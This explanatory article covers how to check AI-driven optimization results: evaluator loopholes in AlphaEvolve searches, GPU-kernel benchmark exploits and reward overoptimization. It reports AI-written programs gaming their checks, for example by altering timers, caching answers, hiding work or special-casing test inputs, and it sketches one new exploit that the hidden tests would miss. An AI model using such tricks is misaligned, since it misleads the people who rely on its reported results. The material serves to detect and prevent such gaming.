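A team can test its evaluator before using it in a search. The best published solution should receive its published score, and a set of deliberately bad answers should fail. These tests are worth repeating after every change, particularly when an AI assistant writes the evaluator. A mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues complained that asking the assistant to update one function sometimes "destroys the rest of the evaluation code".

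The next step is to run the optimizer briefly to expose loopholes. It helps to use a version of the problem with a known optimum, because any score above that optimum means the evaluator has a fault. Georgiev and colleagues included several solved problems as benchmarks, though mainly to see whether AlphaEvolve could find the known answers. For an unsolved problem, someone has to inspect the top candidates. They can add each exploit they find to the collection of bad answers, so that a later change to the evaluator doesn't let it back in.

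A full AlphaEvolve experiment can take thousands of language model calls over several days, so Bäuerle and colleagues built a test stage into their interface that uses less compute. It runs the code and the evaluator in an isolated sandbox and shows the scores and pictures. A language model acting as a critic also checks the setup for weaknesses similar to those on a list of exploits the AlphaEvolve team had already encountered.

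The critic caught common loopholes before the search began, but new ones still often appeared during the runs. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians usually launched an exploratory run, watched how it developed, and restarted it with a revised specification. One participant's record for a single problem begins with short experiments and later moves to runs of several days.

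This is good evidence that loopholes survive such a critic, but it does not show what share the critic catches. The study relied on interviews, messages and usage logs and did not compare searches with and without the critic, and the researchers acknowledge that evidence for their diagnostic tools is limited. Still, one would expect a critic that works from a list of past exploits to miss some loopholes. A trial run can find unlisted loopholes, but only those a short search can reach. In NetHack, the hallucination exploit appeared only when a stronger method explored the game. The final result therefore still needs hidden tests even after a clean trial, and if a loophole surfaces late in a long run, the candidates that inherited it also have to be removed.

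### What a stricter evaluator costs

Strict checks take longer to run. For a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast floating-point evaluator, which they describe as "leaky", and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. A slower evaluator tests fewer candidates for the same money, and a search that is too small may find nothing worth checking.

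Cheng and colleagues propose a cascade, in which fast, rough evaluators screen the candidates and slower, more faithful ones test those that remain. This can save a lot of time. If an exact check takes 100 times as long as the rough one, and one candidate in 1,000 sets a new record on the rough score, applying the exact check only to new records adds 10 percent to the total evaluation time. The exact check should run during the search, because a team that waits until the end may discover that most of the search went into refining an exploit.

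A strict evaluator can also reject real solutions. The function *x*<sup>2</sup> is never negative, but it fails the slope check. Its steepest slope between −1 and 1 is 2, so with a grid spacing of 0.01 the check requires every grid value to be at least 0.01, and the function equals 0 at *x* = 0. A finer grid would not help, because the required margin is always above zero. The function *x*<sup>2</sup> + 0.01 passes. With a spacing of 0.001, adding 0.001 would be enough, but the check would need about ten times as many evaluations.

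This matters because the best solution to an optimization problem often lies exactly at the limit of what the rules allow. In the kissing number problem, the aim is to fit as many equal, non-overlapping spheres as possible around a central one, all touching it. In a tight arrangement, rounding errors can make touching spheres appear to overlap slightly, and a check with no tolerance would reject a correct answer. Georgiev and colleagues added up the overlaps and accepted a total below about 10<sup>−20</sup>, which was small enough for them to prove that an exact arrangement existed. AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 spheres to 593. By contrast, the tolerance in the polygon problem was a loophole because nothing guaranteed that a nearly correct polygon could be made exact.

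Restricting the form of candidates carries a similar risk. In the Fourier transform problem, where a lower number is better, AlphaEvolve had to build its functions from a particular family of polynomials and reached 0.3216. Other mathematicians had announced a bound of 0.3102, and their function may not belong to any such family. If so, AlphaEvolve could not have found it, however long it searched.

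An evaluator can deny credit to an invalid result but keep the code for repair, because a program that fails a check may still be useful. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a candidate exceeded the 600-second time limit. An automatic repair step produced a version that ran in 2.6 seconds and became the best program of that run.

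## Judging how suspicious a high score is

A search can produce thousands of candidates, too many to study closely, and even a careful evaluator lets some exploits through. A team therefore has to decide which candidates to examine first. The easiest to pick out are those with scores no legitimate candidate could reach.

### Results that break a hard limit

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one computation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to run, and several companies use AI agents to write them. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA with 235 kernel-writing tasks, drawn from 124 AI models. The benchmark includes an estimate of the shortest time the hardware could take on each task.

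A processor can perform only so many arithmetic operations per second, and it can move only so many bytes per second to and from its main memory. Since it can do both at once, the slower of the two sets the minimum time:

*T*<sub>SOL</sub> = max(operations ÷ peak operations per second, bytes moved ÷ peak bytes per second)

SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' name for this limit. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a post about an earlier benchmark, works through an example. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 2 × 4,096<sup>3</sup>, or 137 billion, operations. An NVIDIA H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The larger figure is the limit, so a measured time below 0.138 milliseconds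 means something is wrong. Real programs never use the hardware perfectly, so the lab advises a closer look even at a time that barely reaches the limit.

Lin and colleagues build their score from this limit. If *T<sub>k</sub>* is the candidate's time and *T<sub>b</sub>* is the time of an already optimized baseline, the score is

*S* = (*T<sub>b</sub>* − *T*<sub>SOL</sub>) / ((*T<sub>k</sub>* − *T*<sub>SOL</sub>) + (*T<sub>b</sub>* − *T*<sub>SOL</sub>)).

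A candidate that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline is 100, a candidate that takes 60 microseconds scores 50/60, or 0.83. One that appeared to take 40 microseconds would score 50/40, or 1.25, which should be impossible.

Lin and colleagues treat such a result as an "audit signal" and inspect both the candidate and the limit. The coding company Cursor, which ran its own agents on the benchmark, is stricter. Its pipeline invalidates any result faster than the processor can support, according to its report *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*. In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) infer that the benchmark's public site caps scores at 1. A cap makes an impossible time look like a perfect one, so a team should compare the raw time with the limit before calculating the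 score.

An audit is better than automatic rejection because the limit itself can be wrong. NVIDIA's analysis uses the shapes of the inputs but not their values, so it can miss legitimate shortcuts. Scaling Intelligence Lab cites METR's review of the lab's benchmark, which found that some tasks always had the same answer. One task averaged the output of softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to 1. A program that returns the constant average without reading its input is correct and can beat a limit that assumes it reads everything, so the task needs fixing.

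Many exploits never come near the limit. When Lin and colleagues ran their own agents on the benchmark, automatic checks and an AI judge flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent of the total. These were the most common types:

| Exploit | How it lowers the measured time | Flagged | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced precision | Computes with, for example, 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, then converts the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
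| Altered timer | Replaces the functions that measure running time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hidden work | Runs the computation in a separate queue that the timer does not record | 100 | 2.5% |
| Cached output | Saves the right answer during the correctness check and returns it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

Less often, a program skipped the computation after passing its first correctness check, or moved the work to a background thread.

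A program with reduced precision still does the computation, so its runtime can look ordinary. The specification determines whether it is an exploit. Lin and colleagues allowed lower precision if the input and output formats matched and the errors stayed within tight tolerances. Qu and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, generally banned 16-bit arithmetic in 32-bit tasks.

A program's speedup over the reference code is a poor guide to how far it is from the hard limit, the minimum possible runtime. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two (*r* = 0.10). A program can run ten times faster than the reference and still take more than ten times the minimum. But if the reference takes only twice the minimum, a tenfold speedup is impossible.

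In mathematics, a proved bound can serve the same purpose. Georgiev and colleagues note that most of their 67 problems could be stated as upper or lower bounds on some quantity. A search for constructions pushes the quantity in one direction, and a theorem may limit how far it can go. In the cap set problem, for instance, the largest possible set in six dimensions has 112 points. Fixing two coordinates divides the eight-dimensional grid into nine six-dimensional slices, so an eight-dimensional cap set has at most 9 × 112 = 1,008 points. A reported set of 1,100 must be a mistake, but a false report of 600 would not break this bound, so the evaluator still has to check every set for three points on a line.

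A proved bound helps only if someone applies it. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of AI models as graders of university-level proofs, describes a task that asked for a rotationally symmetric Venn diagram made of identical convex polygons. A 1975 theorem by Branko Grünbaum rules out such diagrams for six or more polygons. One model claimed to construct them anyway, using a vague argument about small perturbations. A judge that recognized the object as impossible still gave the answer half marks, and other judges gave it 0.9 out of 1. A team would do better to stop the process whenever a result conflicts with a theorem, and resume only after someone explains the conflict.

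A perfect score should also be checked, although it may be real. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve search for a measure of progress in a procedure that simplifies geometric shapes. In early runs, some candidates used information that revealed the step count, such as the number of certain objects created so far. The step count changes at every step, whether or not the shape gets simpler. Plots of the results helped the researchers see when an apparently perfect score came from weak tests or a scoring defect.

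### Why exploits collect at the top

Most suspicious results break no known limit. In those cases, a candidate's rank is often the best guide to what to check. Suppose a search produces 9,990 genuine candidates and 10 exploits. The genuine candidates' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every exploit scores 5. Exploits make up 0.1 percent of the pool, so a random sample of ten would contain no exploits about 99 percent of the time.

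An honest candidate has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of scoring above 5, so the chance that any of the 9,990 honest candidates does so is about 0.3 percent. The exploits therefore have about a 99.7 percent chance of filling the whole top ten.

This depends on how well the exploits score. If they scored 3 instead of 5, about 13 honest candidates would rank above them, and a team that checked only the top ten would miss every exploit about 86 percent of the time. Exploits would still make up more than 40 percent of the candidates that scored 3 or higher.

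Even without exploits, the best score in a large pool tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decisions based on uncertain estimates. Even when each estimate is unbiased, choosing the highest one favors options whose errors happened to raise their estimates. If three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 10,000 options, it averages about 3.85.

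The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They calculated an average disappointment of 0.22 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, but corrected it to 0.54 in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation.

Measuring the winner again, with fresh random errors, gives a fair estimate of its value. Statisticians can also correct the original estimate, but *Valuing Winners* (2026) reports that the best method depends on how much the options differ. Neither approach corrects for exploits. A repeat measurement that confirms the score rules out luck, but a program that has altered the timer will also get the same excellent time when the same evaluator runs it again.

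Random error and exploits also have different effects on the choice of a winner. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score equal to the true value plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with a mean of 0, the expected true value of a candidate with score *s* is

*s* × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(noise)).

When the two variances are equal, a candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 2. But the expected true value still rises with the score, so the top candidate remains the best choice. Exploits can reverse this relationship. If the exploits in the example are worthless, candidates that score 5 are worth less on average than those that score 3.

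Gao and colleagues found such a reversal in an experiment with reward models, which are trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. A language model then wrote *n* answers, and a small reward model picked the best. As *n* increased, the large model's score for the chosen answer first rose and then fell. The curve followed

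*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where *d*<sup>2</sup> = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones. The true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and more selection then lowers it. The researchers chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, which makes the fit more convincing, but using 60 times as many answers increased *d* by only about 30 percent, from 2.4 to 3.2.

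How much selection helps also depends on how much data the evaluator was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on different numbers of comparisons between answers. The attainable improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By this rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the attainable improvement by only about 40 percent. Searching harder cannot make up for the missing data, and beyond a certain point it risks selecting answers that the reward model scored too high.

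Two studies of coding agents suggest that exploits don't always get the highest scores. Shetty and Jain (2025) tested models on speeding up real software and counted a solution as successful only if it reached 95 percent of an expert's speedup. Exploits that passed the correctness tests made up 18 percent of attempts, but this rate fell as the researchers raised the required speedup. They conclude that most exploits were crude tricks with modest gains. That is plausible, but the exploit rate is a share of all attempts, and fewer attempts of any kind pass a stricter threshold. The rate could therefore fall even if exploits remained just as common among the successes.

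*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reports that an AI judge found only 17 exploits among 2,300 passing attempts, and no significant increase when a selector model chose among several next steps. The tasks were scored pass or fail, so an exploit could not score higher than an honest solution. The selection example applies more directly to open-ended scores, where an exploit's score can keep rising after honest candidates have stopped improving.

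### What passing a check means

Suppose a team checks every candidate with a test that catches 90 percent of exploits (its recall) and wrongly flags 5 percent of legitimate candidates (its false-alarm rate). The chance that a passing candidate is an exploit also depends on the base rate, the share of all candidates that are exploits. SOL-ExecBench's 14.5 percent can serve as an example base rate, though it counts flagged submissions and so may include false alarms and leave out undetected exploits.

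Of 10,000 submissions with that base rate, 1,450 are exploits, and the test misses 145 of them. It passes about 8,122 of the 8,550 honest submissions. Exploits are therefore 145 of the roughly 8,267 unflagged submissions, or 1.8 percent.

Record scores are likely to have a different base rate of exploits. If six of the ten candidates scoring 5 in the earlier example were exploits and four were real breakthroughs, the base rate would be 60 percent. Among 10,000 such records, the same test would miss 600 of the 6,000 exploits and pass 3,800 of the 4,000 honest results. Exploits would then make up 13.6 percent of the 4,400 records that passed, so a pass is less reassuring for a record than for an ordinary submission.

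The calculation is simpler with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is an exploit by

(1 − recall) / (1 − false-alarm rate) = 0.10 / 0.95,

or about 0.105. Odds of 60 to 40 become about 0.16 to 1, which is again 13.6 percent. A second test with the same error rates would bring the figure down to 1.6 percent if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. If it missed exactly the same exploits, a second pass would add no reassurance. Two AI judges that read the same code are therefore a weaker combination than one judge and a test on new inputs.

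Recall may also be lower for records than for ordinary candidates, because a search that runs against a check for long enough can select for exploits that the check misses. If recall fell to 50 percent, 44 percent of the unflagged records would be exploits.

Checking new best results first saves work, as a cascade of evaluators does. Qu and colleagues gave their agents' GPU kernels an extra test on unusual inputs. When the agents ran the test themselves, they averaged about 0.77 tests per candidate, which took an estimated quarter of their reserved processor time. The team then had software test new best results automatically, which covered only 2.6 percent of candidates but 94.9 percent of new best results. Of the new best results tested, 95.9 percent passed and 1.8 percent failed outright. The test is designed to catch fragile programs rather than deliberate tricks, but these figures suggest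 that new best results from a well-guarded search need not be mostly false.

The drawback of this saving is that later candidates can inherit code that nobody checked, or tricks that no rule yet forbids. On one of Qu and colleagues' tasks, the GPU kernels leading to the best result ran short timing tests on first use to choose between versions of their code. They did this for roughly the first third of the run, until the team's rules banned it as an exploit. Removing the tests cut the speedup over the baseline from 25.36-fold to 23.88-fold, but the search soon recovered the loss.

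### When an improbable score is real

In the example with six exploits and four breakthroughs, all ten candidates score 5. Rejecting every candidate with that score would remove the exploits but also lose all four breakthroughs. How much suspicion a high score should raise depends on how much more often exploits reach it than breakthroughs do, and a team searching for something new rarely knows either rate.

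Some very large gains hold up. On 209 tasks, Qu and colleagues' programs had a median speedup of 3.78-fold over the benchmark's baseline, but one had a speedup of 1,062-fold. The benchmark's site ran that program on its own hardware and marked it correct. This is much better evidence than the agents' own timing, though it still depends on the site's checks.

*Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (2025) describes another large speedup, in a search for small mathematical structures that help prove some problems are hard to solve even approximately. The program that verified each structure was slow, so the researchers used AlphaEvolve to write a faster one. They worried mainly that it would find a fast verifier that gave wrong answers, so they tested each candidate on a set of synthetic problems and asked a separate language model to certify that the code was correct. One of the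 verifiers was 10,000 times faster than the original on problems of size 14.

The large speedup is much less surprising given that the original used brute force and the new version moved most of the calculation from slow Python code to a highly optimized numerical library. Other programmers can test this explanation by timing the two parts of the calculation separately. The same gain would be alarming if the original had already been close to the best possible.

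## Testing optimized code under new conditions

A program's score depends on the inputs, hardware and resource use that the evaluator covered. To find out whether a gain is real, a team can change those conditions and measure again. The main tool for this is the hidden test, which is kept out of the search so that programs can't be selected for passing it.

In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Stanford retested GPU kernels under stricter rules. They used KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks in which a language model has to speed up a computation written in PyTorch, a widely used AI software library. Seven models made five attempts at each task, and the researchers kept each model's fastest correct attempt. A kernel's speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by its own. Under the standard rules, the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged a speedup of 1.43. Under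 the stricter rules it averaged 0.88, so its kernels were typically slower than PyTorch.

### New input values

One task was ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves all others unchanged. The benchmark tested it on random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU does not change. GPT-5.5's kernel returned the input array untouched if it was the size used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216, and computed ReLU for any other size. On the test, the kernel appeared to be 374 times faster than PyTorch.

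A comparison with the hardware's minimum running time would have raised suspicion, but a test on negative numbers proves that the kernel gives wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues ran every kernel on four versions of the input:

| Input values | Problems the version can expose |
|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary errors |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow, and rounding errors that build up in large sums |
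| Multiplied by 0.01 | Underflow, and division by very small numbers |
| Multiplied by −1 | Shortcuts that work only on positive numbers |

A kernel had to pass all four tests to count as correct. Negation caught the most failures, including that of the ReLU kernel, which returned negative numbers instead of zeros.

The other two changes mostly exposed honest mistakes. In one task, GPT-5.5's kernel calculated a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is algebraically correct, but a computer loses precision when it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. The kernel's error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs, 0.236 on the enlarged ones and 0.089 on the reduced ones. A team should still reject such a kernel, but should not report every failed hidden test as an exploit.

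More tests on arrays of positive numbers would not have exposed the ReLU shortcut, which is right for all of them. Passing random tests is evidence only about inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If a program fails on a share *p* of such inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent random tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 has only a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 tests, so 3,000 passes are good evidence that failures are rarer than that.

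### New sizes and workloads

Zhang and colleagues changed the values in the arrays but kept their sizes, because programmers legitimately write GPU kernels for particular sizes. In one task with 64 channels of data, GPT-5.5's kernel had a loop that ran exactly 64 times. Because this number was fixed in advance, the compiler could write out all the steps and keep the intermediate results in the processor's fastest memory. The kernel was 2.2 times faster than PyTorch. It would have failed a test with 128 channels, even though it used a standard technique. There is no good engineering reason, however, to skip a computation because the test values happen to be positive. Changing the size would also have missed the ReLU exploit, since that kernel computed the right answer for every size except the benchmark's.

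Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* that tasks with a single input configuration are unsuitable for finding general-purpose GPU kernels. Their own benchmark varies the input settings and the initial state of the model. Their system's average speedup on 200 KernelBench tasks fell from 3.13x to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws.

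The sizes to test depend on the claim. A kernel for one layer of one AI model needs to work only at that layer's size, while a replacement for a library function has to work at every size the library accepts. The team should state the range in its claim and test all of it. Outside that range, a kernel should stop with an error instead of returning a wrong answer.

For larger programs, a new condition may be a different workload, such as more machines or a different mix of jobs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, built a tool that searches for workloads on which an AI-evolved program does worse than the human-written program it replaced. The original serves as the reference, so nobody has to know the ideal answer. The tool looks for four kinds of weakness:

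- The new program crashes or returns an invalid result where the original succeeds.
- It takes longer than the original by more than a chosen factor.
- It uses more memory by more than a chosen factor.
- It returns a worse solution.

The tool first extracts the workload's parameters from the evaluator's code, and a language model works out which combinations are valid. A separate AI agent then searches for each kind of weakness. The tool favors workloads that change how often each line of the new program runs, since these are more likely to reveal a different fault. It determines whether there is a weakness by running both programs, so the result does not depend on an agent's opinion.

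Zhou and colleagues tested 30 evolved programs for five computing tasks and found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory use, 7 crashes or invalid results, and 6 in solution quality. One crash came from a program that spreads an AI model's experts over graphics processors. The original program handed out extra copies of busy experts one at a time, while the evolved version handed out up to 20 at once from a list of the busiest experts. With only 8 experts and room for 288 copies, the evolved version crashed when it tried to read a ninth entry from a list of 8.

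These 49 weaknesses do not show how often the programs would fail in use, because the tool is designed to find bad cases. It counts any valid workload with a lower-quality solution, even though a method that is better on most workloads may well be worse on a few. A crash on a valid workload needs fixing, but a slightly worse solution on an unusual one may be acceptable. On a task that places AI models on processors, the search took only 2.4 processor-hours and about $9 in language model fees.

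### A fairer baseline

A speedup can also be misleading when the program used for comparison is unnecessarily slow. Recent NVIDIA processors have special units that multiply matrices much faster at slightly reduced precision. PyTorch can use them for ordinary 32-bit numbers, but only if the user turns on a setting that KernelBench had left off. A kernel that merely turned on these units could therefore look like a major improvement. Suppose PyTorch takes 8 milliseconds with the setting off and 4 with it on. A kernel that takes 5 milliseconds has a speedup of 1.6 over PyTorch with the setting off, but 0.8 with it on.

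Zhang and colleagues turned the setting on and measured its effect separately from that of the hidden tests. On single operations such as ReLU, the hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline lowered it further to 0.90. On chains of operations, which often include a matrix multiplication, the new baseline accounted for nearly all of the drop, lowering the average from 1.67 to 0.88 before the hidden tests lowered it to 0.85.

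They also counted the tasks that each change affected. The baseline alone affected 21.2 percent of tasks, the hidden tests alone 11.6 percent, and both together 2.4 percent. The baseline affected a task if it cut at least one model's speedup by half or more, and the hidden tests affected a task if at least one model's kernel passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. The percentages therefore measure how widely each problem occurred among the seven models, not how much each change contributed to the fall from 1.43 to 0.88.

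The new baseline was still somewhat lenient because the researchers did not use PyTorch's own automatic optimizer, but the test was also hard on the models, which had to write each kernel without feedback from earlier attempts. Models could still produce real gains against a fast baseline. GPT-5.5 averaged a speedup of 1.63 on chains of operations with a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses the special units by default. The low overall result corrects an inflated measurement but does not set a limit on what AI-written kernels can achieve.

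### Costs that nobody scored

A program can give correct answers and beat a fair baseline but still have drawbacks that the benchmark does not measure. KernelBench scored speed but did not measure memory use, and 28 percent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch. Such a kernel may run fast in a test and then fail in a real system with no memory to spare. For software repairs, *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) lists other problems that ordinary tests miss, including duplicated logic, needless complexity and fragile assumptions.

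Some slowdowns appear only as the workload grows. In the model-placement task, the original program put each AI model on the least loaded processor, which took one pass over the processors per model. One evolved version compared every processor with all the others before each placement. Doubling the number of processors doubles the original's running time but quadruples the new program's. The extra time matters when demand changes and an operator needs a new placement quickly. A team can detect the problem by timing both programs at several sizes, including some well beyond those in the evaluator.

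A team that finds such a weakness can add a penalty for it to the score. Zhou and colleagues ran their tool on every candidate during a new search and gave a large penalty to any with a weakness. Warning the language model in its instructions about the four kinds of weakness had not been enough. With the penalty, the gain over the human program fell from 49 percent to 3.9 percent in database scheduling, and from 19 percent to nothing in model placement. But the penalty did not reduce the gain in every task. In balancing experts, the score rose from 0.141 to 0.153, compared with 0.126 for the human program.

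The tool found no weaknesses in the final programs, but it had become part of the evaluator, so the search had selected programs that passed it. A team that selects programs with a test needs another test, one the search hasn't used, to check the final result.

### Gains that shrink on new data

A gain can shrink on new data even if nobody has exploited anything. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and scored them on one dataset, while the researchers kept a separate test set.

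The error on the scoring data fell sharply early in the search, but the test results improved less than this suggested. Kramár and colleagues think much of the early drop was luck. A probe's training starts from random values, and some happen to produce a better score. This is another instance of the optimizer's curse, which the researchers reduced by training each design several times before scoring it.

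The final design still improved on the one AlphaEvolve started from, lowering weighted test error from 3.53 percent to 2.53 percent. The largest improvement was on attacks placed inside very long inputs, where the share missed fell from 88 percent to 5 percent. That comparison somewhat favors the new design, because the score used in the search had included some long inputs.

The score had not included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and the results on them were mixed. The share of missed attacks rose from 2.4 to 11.3 percent for known jailbreaks but fell from 43 to 28 percent for a set that another AI model had written. An average would have hidden this difference. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a short run, tracking several measures that the search does not optimize, and finding out why those measures lag before starting a longer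 run.

### Software repairs that pass their tests

Researchers in automated program repair met the same problem more than a decade ago. Their systems searched for patches, or code changes, that would make a faulty program pass a set of tests. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches reported for three systems, including GenProg, and found that the overwhelming majority were incorrect. Most did not even pass the tests, though errors in the evaluation software had made it seem that they did.

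*How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) recounts that after Qi and colleagues corrected those errors, patches that passed the tests still far outnumbered patches that worked, and most of the passing ones amounted to deleting part of the program. The researchers then built Kali, a system that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many correct patches as the three earlier systems. Any team can run the same check by comparing a sophisticated search with a deliberately crude method. If the crude method scores as well, the score is weak evidence of the search's quality.

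Today's AI coding agents write much better patches, but a patch can still pass the tests and be incorrect. Many studies use SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one study in which 7.8 percent of the patches that passed were incorrect, and another in which 12.75 percent of patches were incorrect but passed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) attribute 36.4 percent of the clearly incorrect patches they examined to faulty extra changes. They advise running all of a project's functional tests by default and looking closely at any patch that changes more behavior than the problem required.

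A project may not want a patch even if it is correct. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a study of pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had previously accepted, and approved only 68 percent of those. Even after adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

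Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to solve the problem or broke other code, and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the result doesn't show that half the patches were wrong. The agents also had no chance to respond to a review, as a human developer normally would, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. The result is best read as a measure of how much of what maintainers want a test suite fails to check.

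### What hidden tests miss

A hidden test can be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30 percent of them are broken. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, so they failed working code. Others checked too little of the requested feature and passed incomplete code. Human reviewers identified thin test coverage as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1 percent.

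A stricter test can make results look better. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the permitted numerical error from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99 to 83 percent, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25. Many of the rejected kernels were legitimate but added long lists of numbers in a different order from PyTorch, which changes the rounding. These kernels also tended to be slow, so removing them raised the average.

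Some exploits passed all four versions of the input. Zhang and colleagues had two AI judges read the 453 kernels that passed and still ran faster than PyTorch. Both judges flagged the same six kernels, and the researchers concluded that four were exploits and two were legitimate uses of a fixed size. The count of four excludes kernels that only one judge flagged, including eight with incorrect algebra whose errors were too small for the tests to detect.

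One of the four exploits computed the average of about a billion table entries but matched the labels to the rows instead of the columns. Because the data were random, this error barely changed the average. A table with larger values in the positively labeled columns would have exposed it.

Another kernel multiplied the numbers in a row one after another and stopped when the running product reached exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues classify this as an exploit, but its output is right for all finite numbers, because zero times any of them is still zero. The 4.3-fold speedup is more doubtful because it depends on the data. Products of numbers between 0 and 1 soon become too small for the computer to represent, which lets the kernel stop early, but other data might require the full calculation. The researchers checked correctness on all four versions of the input but measured speed only on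 the original one, so their tests don't show how much of the speedup carries over to other data.

The four versions also have a gap that a new exploit could use. In the ReLU task, each version contains only positive numbers or only negative ones. A kernel could check the first number, return the input unchanged if it is positive, and return all zeros otherwise. This kernel would pass every test but fail on any array with mixed signs.

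Hidden tests also become less reliable when a search receives their results. If each new exploit has a 1 percent chance of passing a hidden test, a search that tries 300 of them independently has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that passes. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model could adjust its answers if it received a list of the tests it had failed. A team can use one set of hidden tests during development and keep another for a single check at the end.

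### Proving that two programs agree

For some programs, a team can prove that the old and new versions give the same output for every possible input. This method is well established in superoptimization, the search for the fastest sequence of machine instructions that does the same job as a given program. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, introduced a system called STOKE that makes random changes to a program and tends to keep those that lower its cost. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives the cost of a candidate *R* for an original program *T* as

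cost(*R*, *T*) = ω<sub>e</sub> × eq(*R*, *T*) + ω<sub>p</sub> × perf(*R*).

Here eq measures how far the two programs' outputs differ, perf measures how slow the candidate is, and the two weights set their relative importance. During the search, STOKE can estimate eq quickly from a few test inputs. A candidate that passes those tests then goes to a solver, a program that treats both versions as logical formulas and looks for an input on which they disagree. The solver may prove that no such input exists, which means the versions are equivalent, or it may find one, which becomes a new test.

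Shifting a whole number's binary digits one place to the right is usually faster than dividing it by two, and the results agree for every positive number. But for −1, division that rounds toward zero gives 0, while the shift gives −1. A solver can find this case even if nobody thought to test negative numbers. Testing every 64-bit number at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

Such proofs are much harder for programs with loops, because the solver has to account for any number of repetitions. The original STOKE handled only code without loops. Rounding is another difficulty, because the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Many legitimate GPU kernels change the order of additions, so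 they would fail a proof of exact equality. A useful proof would have to show that the difference in outputs always stays below some limit, and it would still not cover speed or memory.

An equivalence proof is also useful only if the original program is worth copying. Like the task that averaged the output of softmax, three KernelBench tasks have the same answer for every input, which for these three is zero. GPT-5.5 returned zeros without doing the computation, for speedups of 71, 34 and 235 times. Neither a hidden test nor a proof could have found an error, because the output was correct. Zhang and colleagues ran PyTorch's version of all 250 tasks on different random inputs to find outputs that never changed, then removed these three tasks.

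## Testing strategies learned in games and simulators

Unlike an optimized version of existing code, a strategy learned in a game or simulator usually has no original to compare it with, and its score depends on the opponent or simulated world as well as on the strategy. A team can still replay what the agent did, change the opponent or the simulator, try the strategy on real equipment, and see whether other players improve after studying it.

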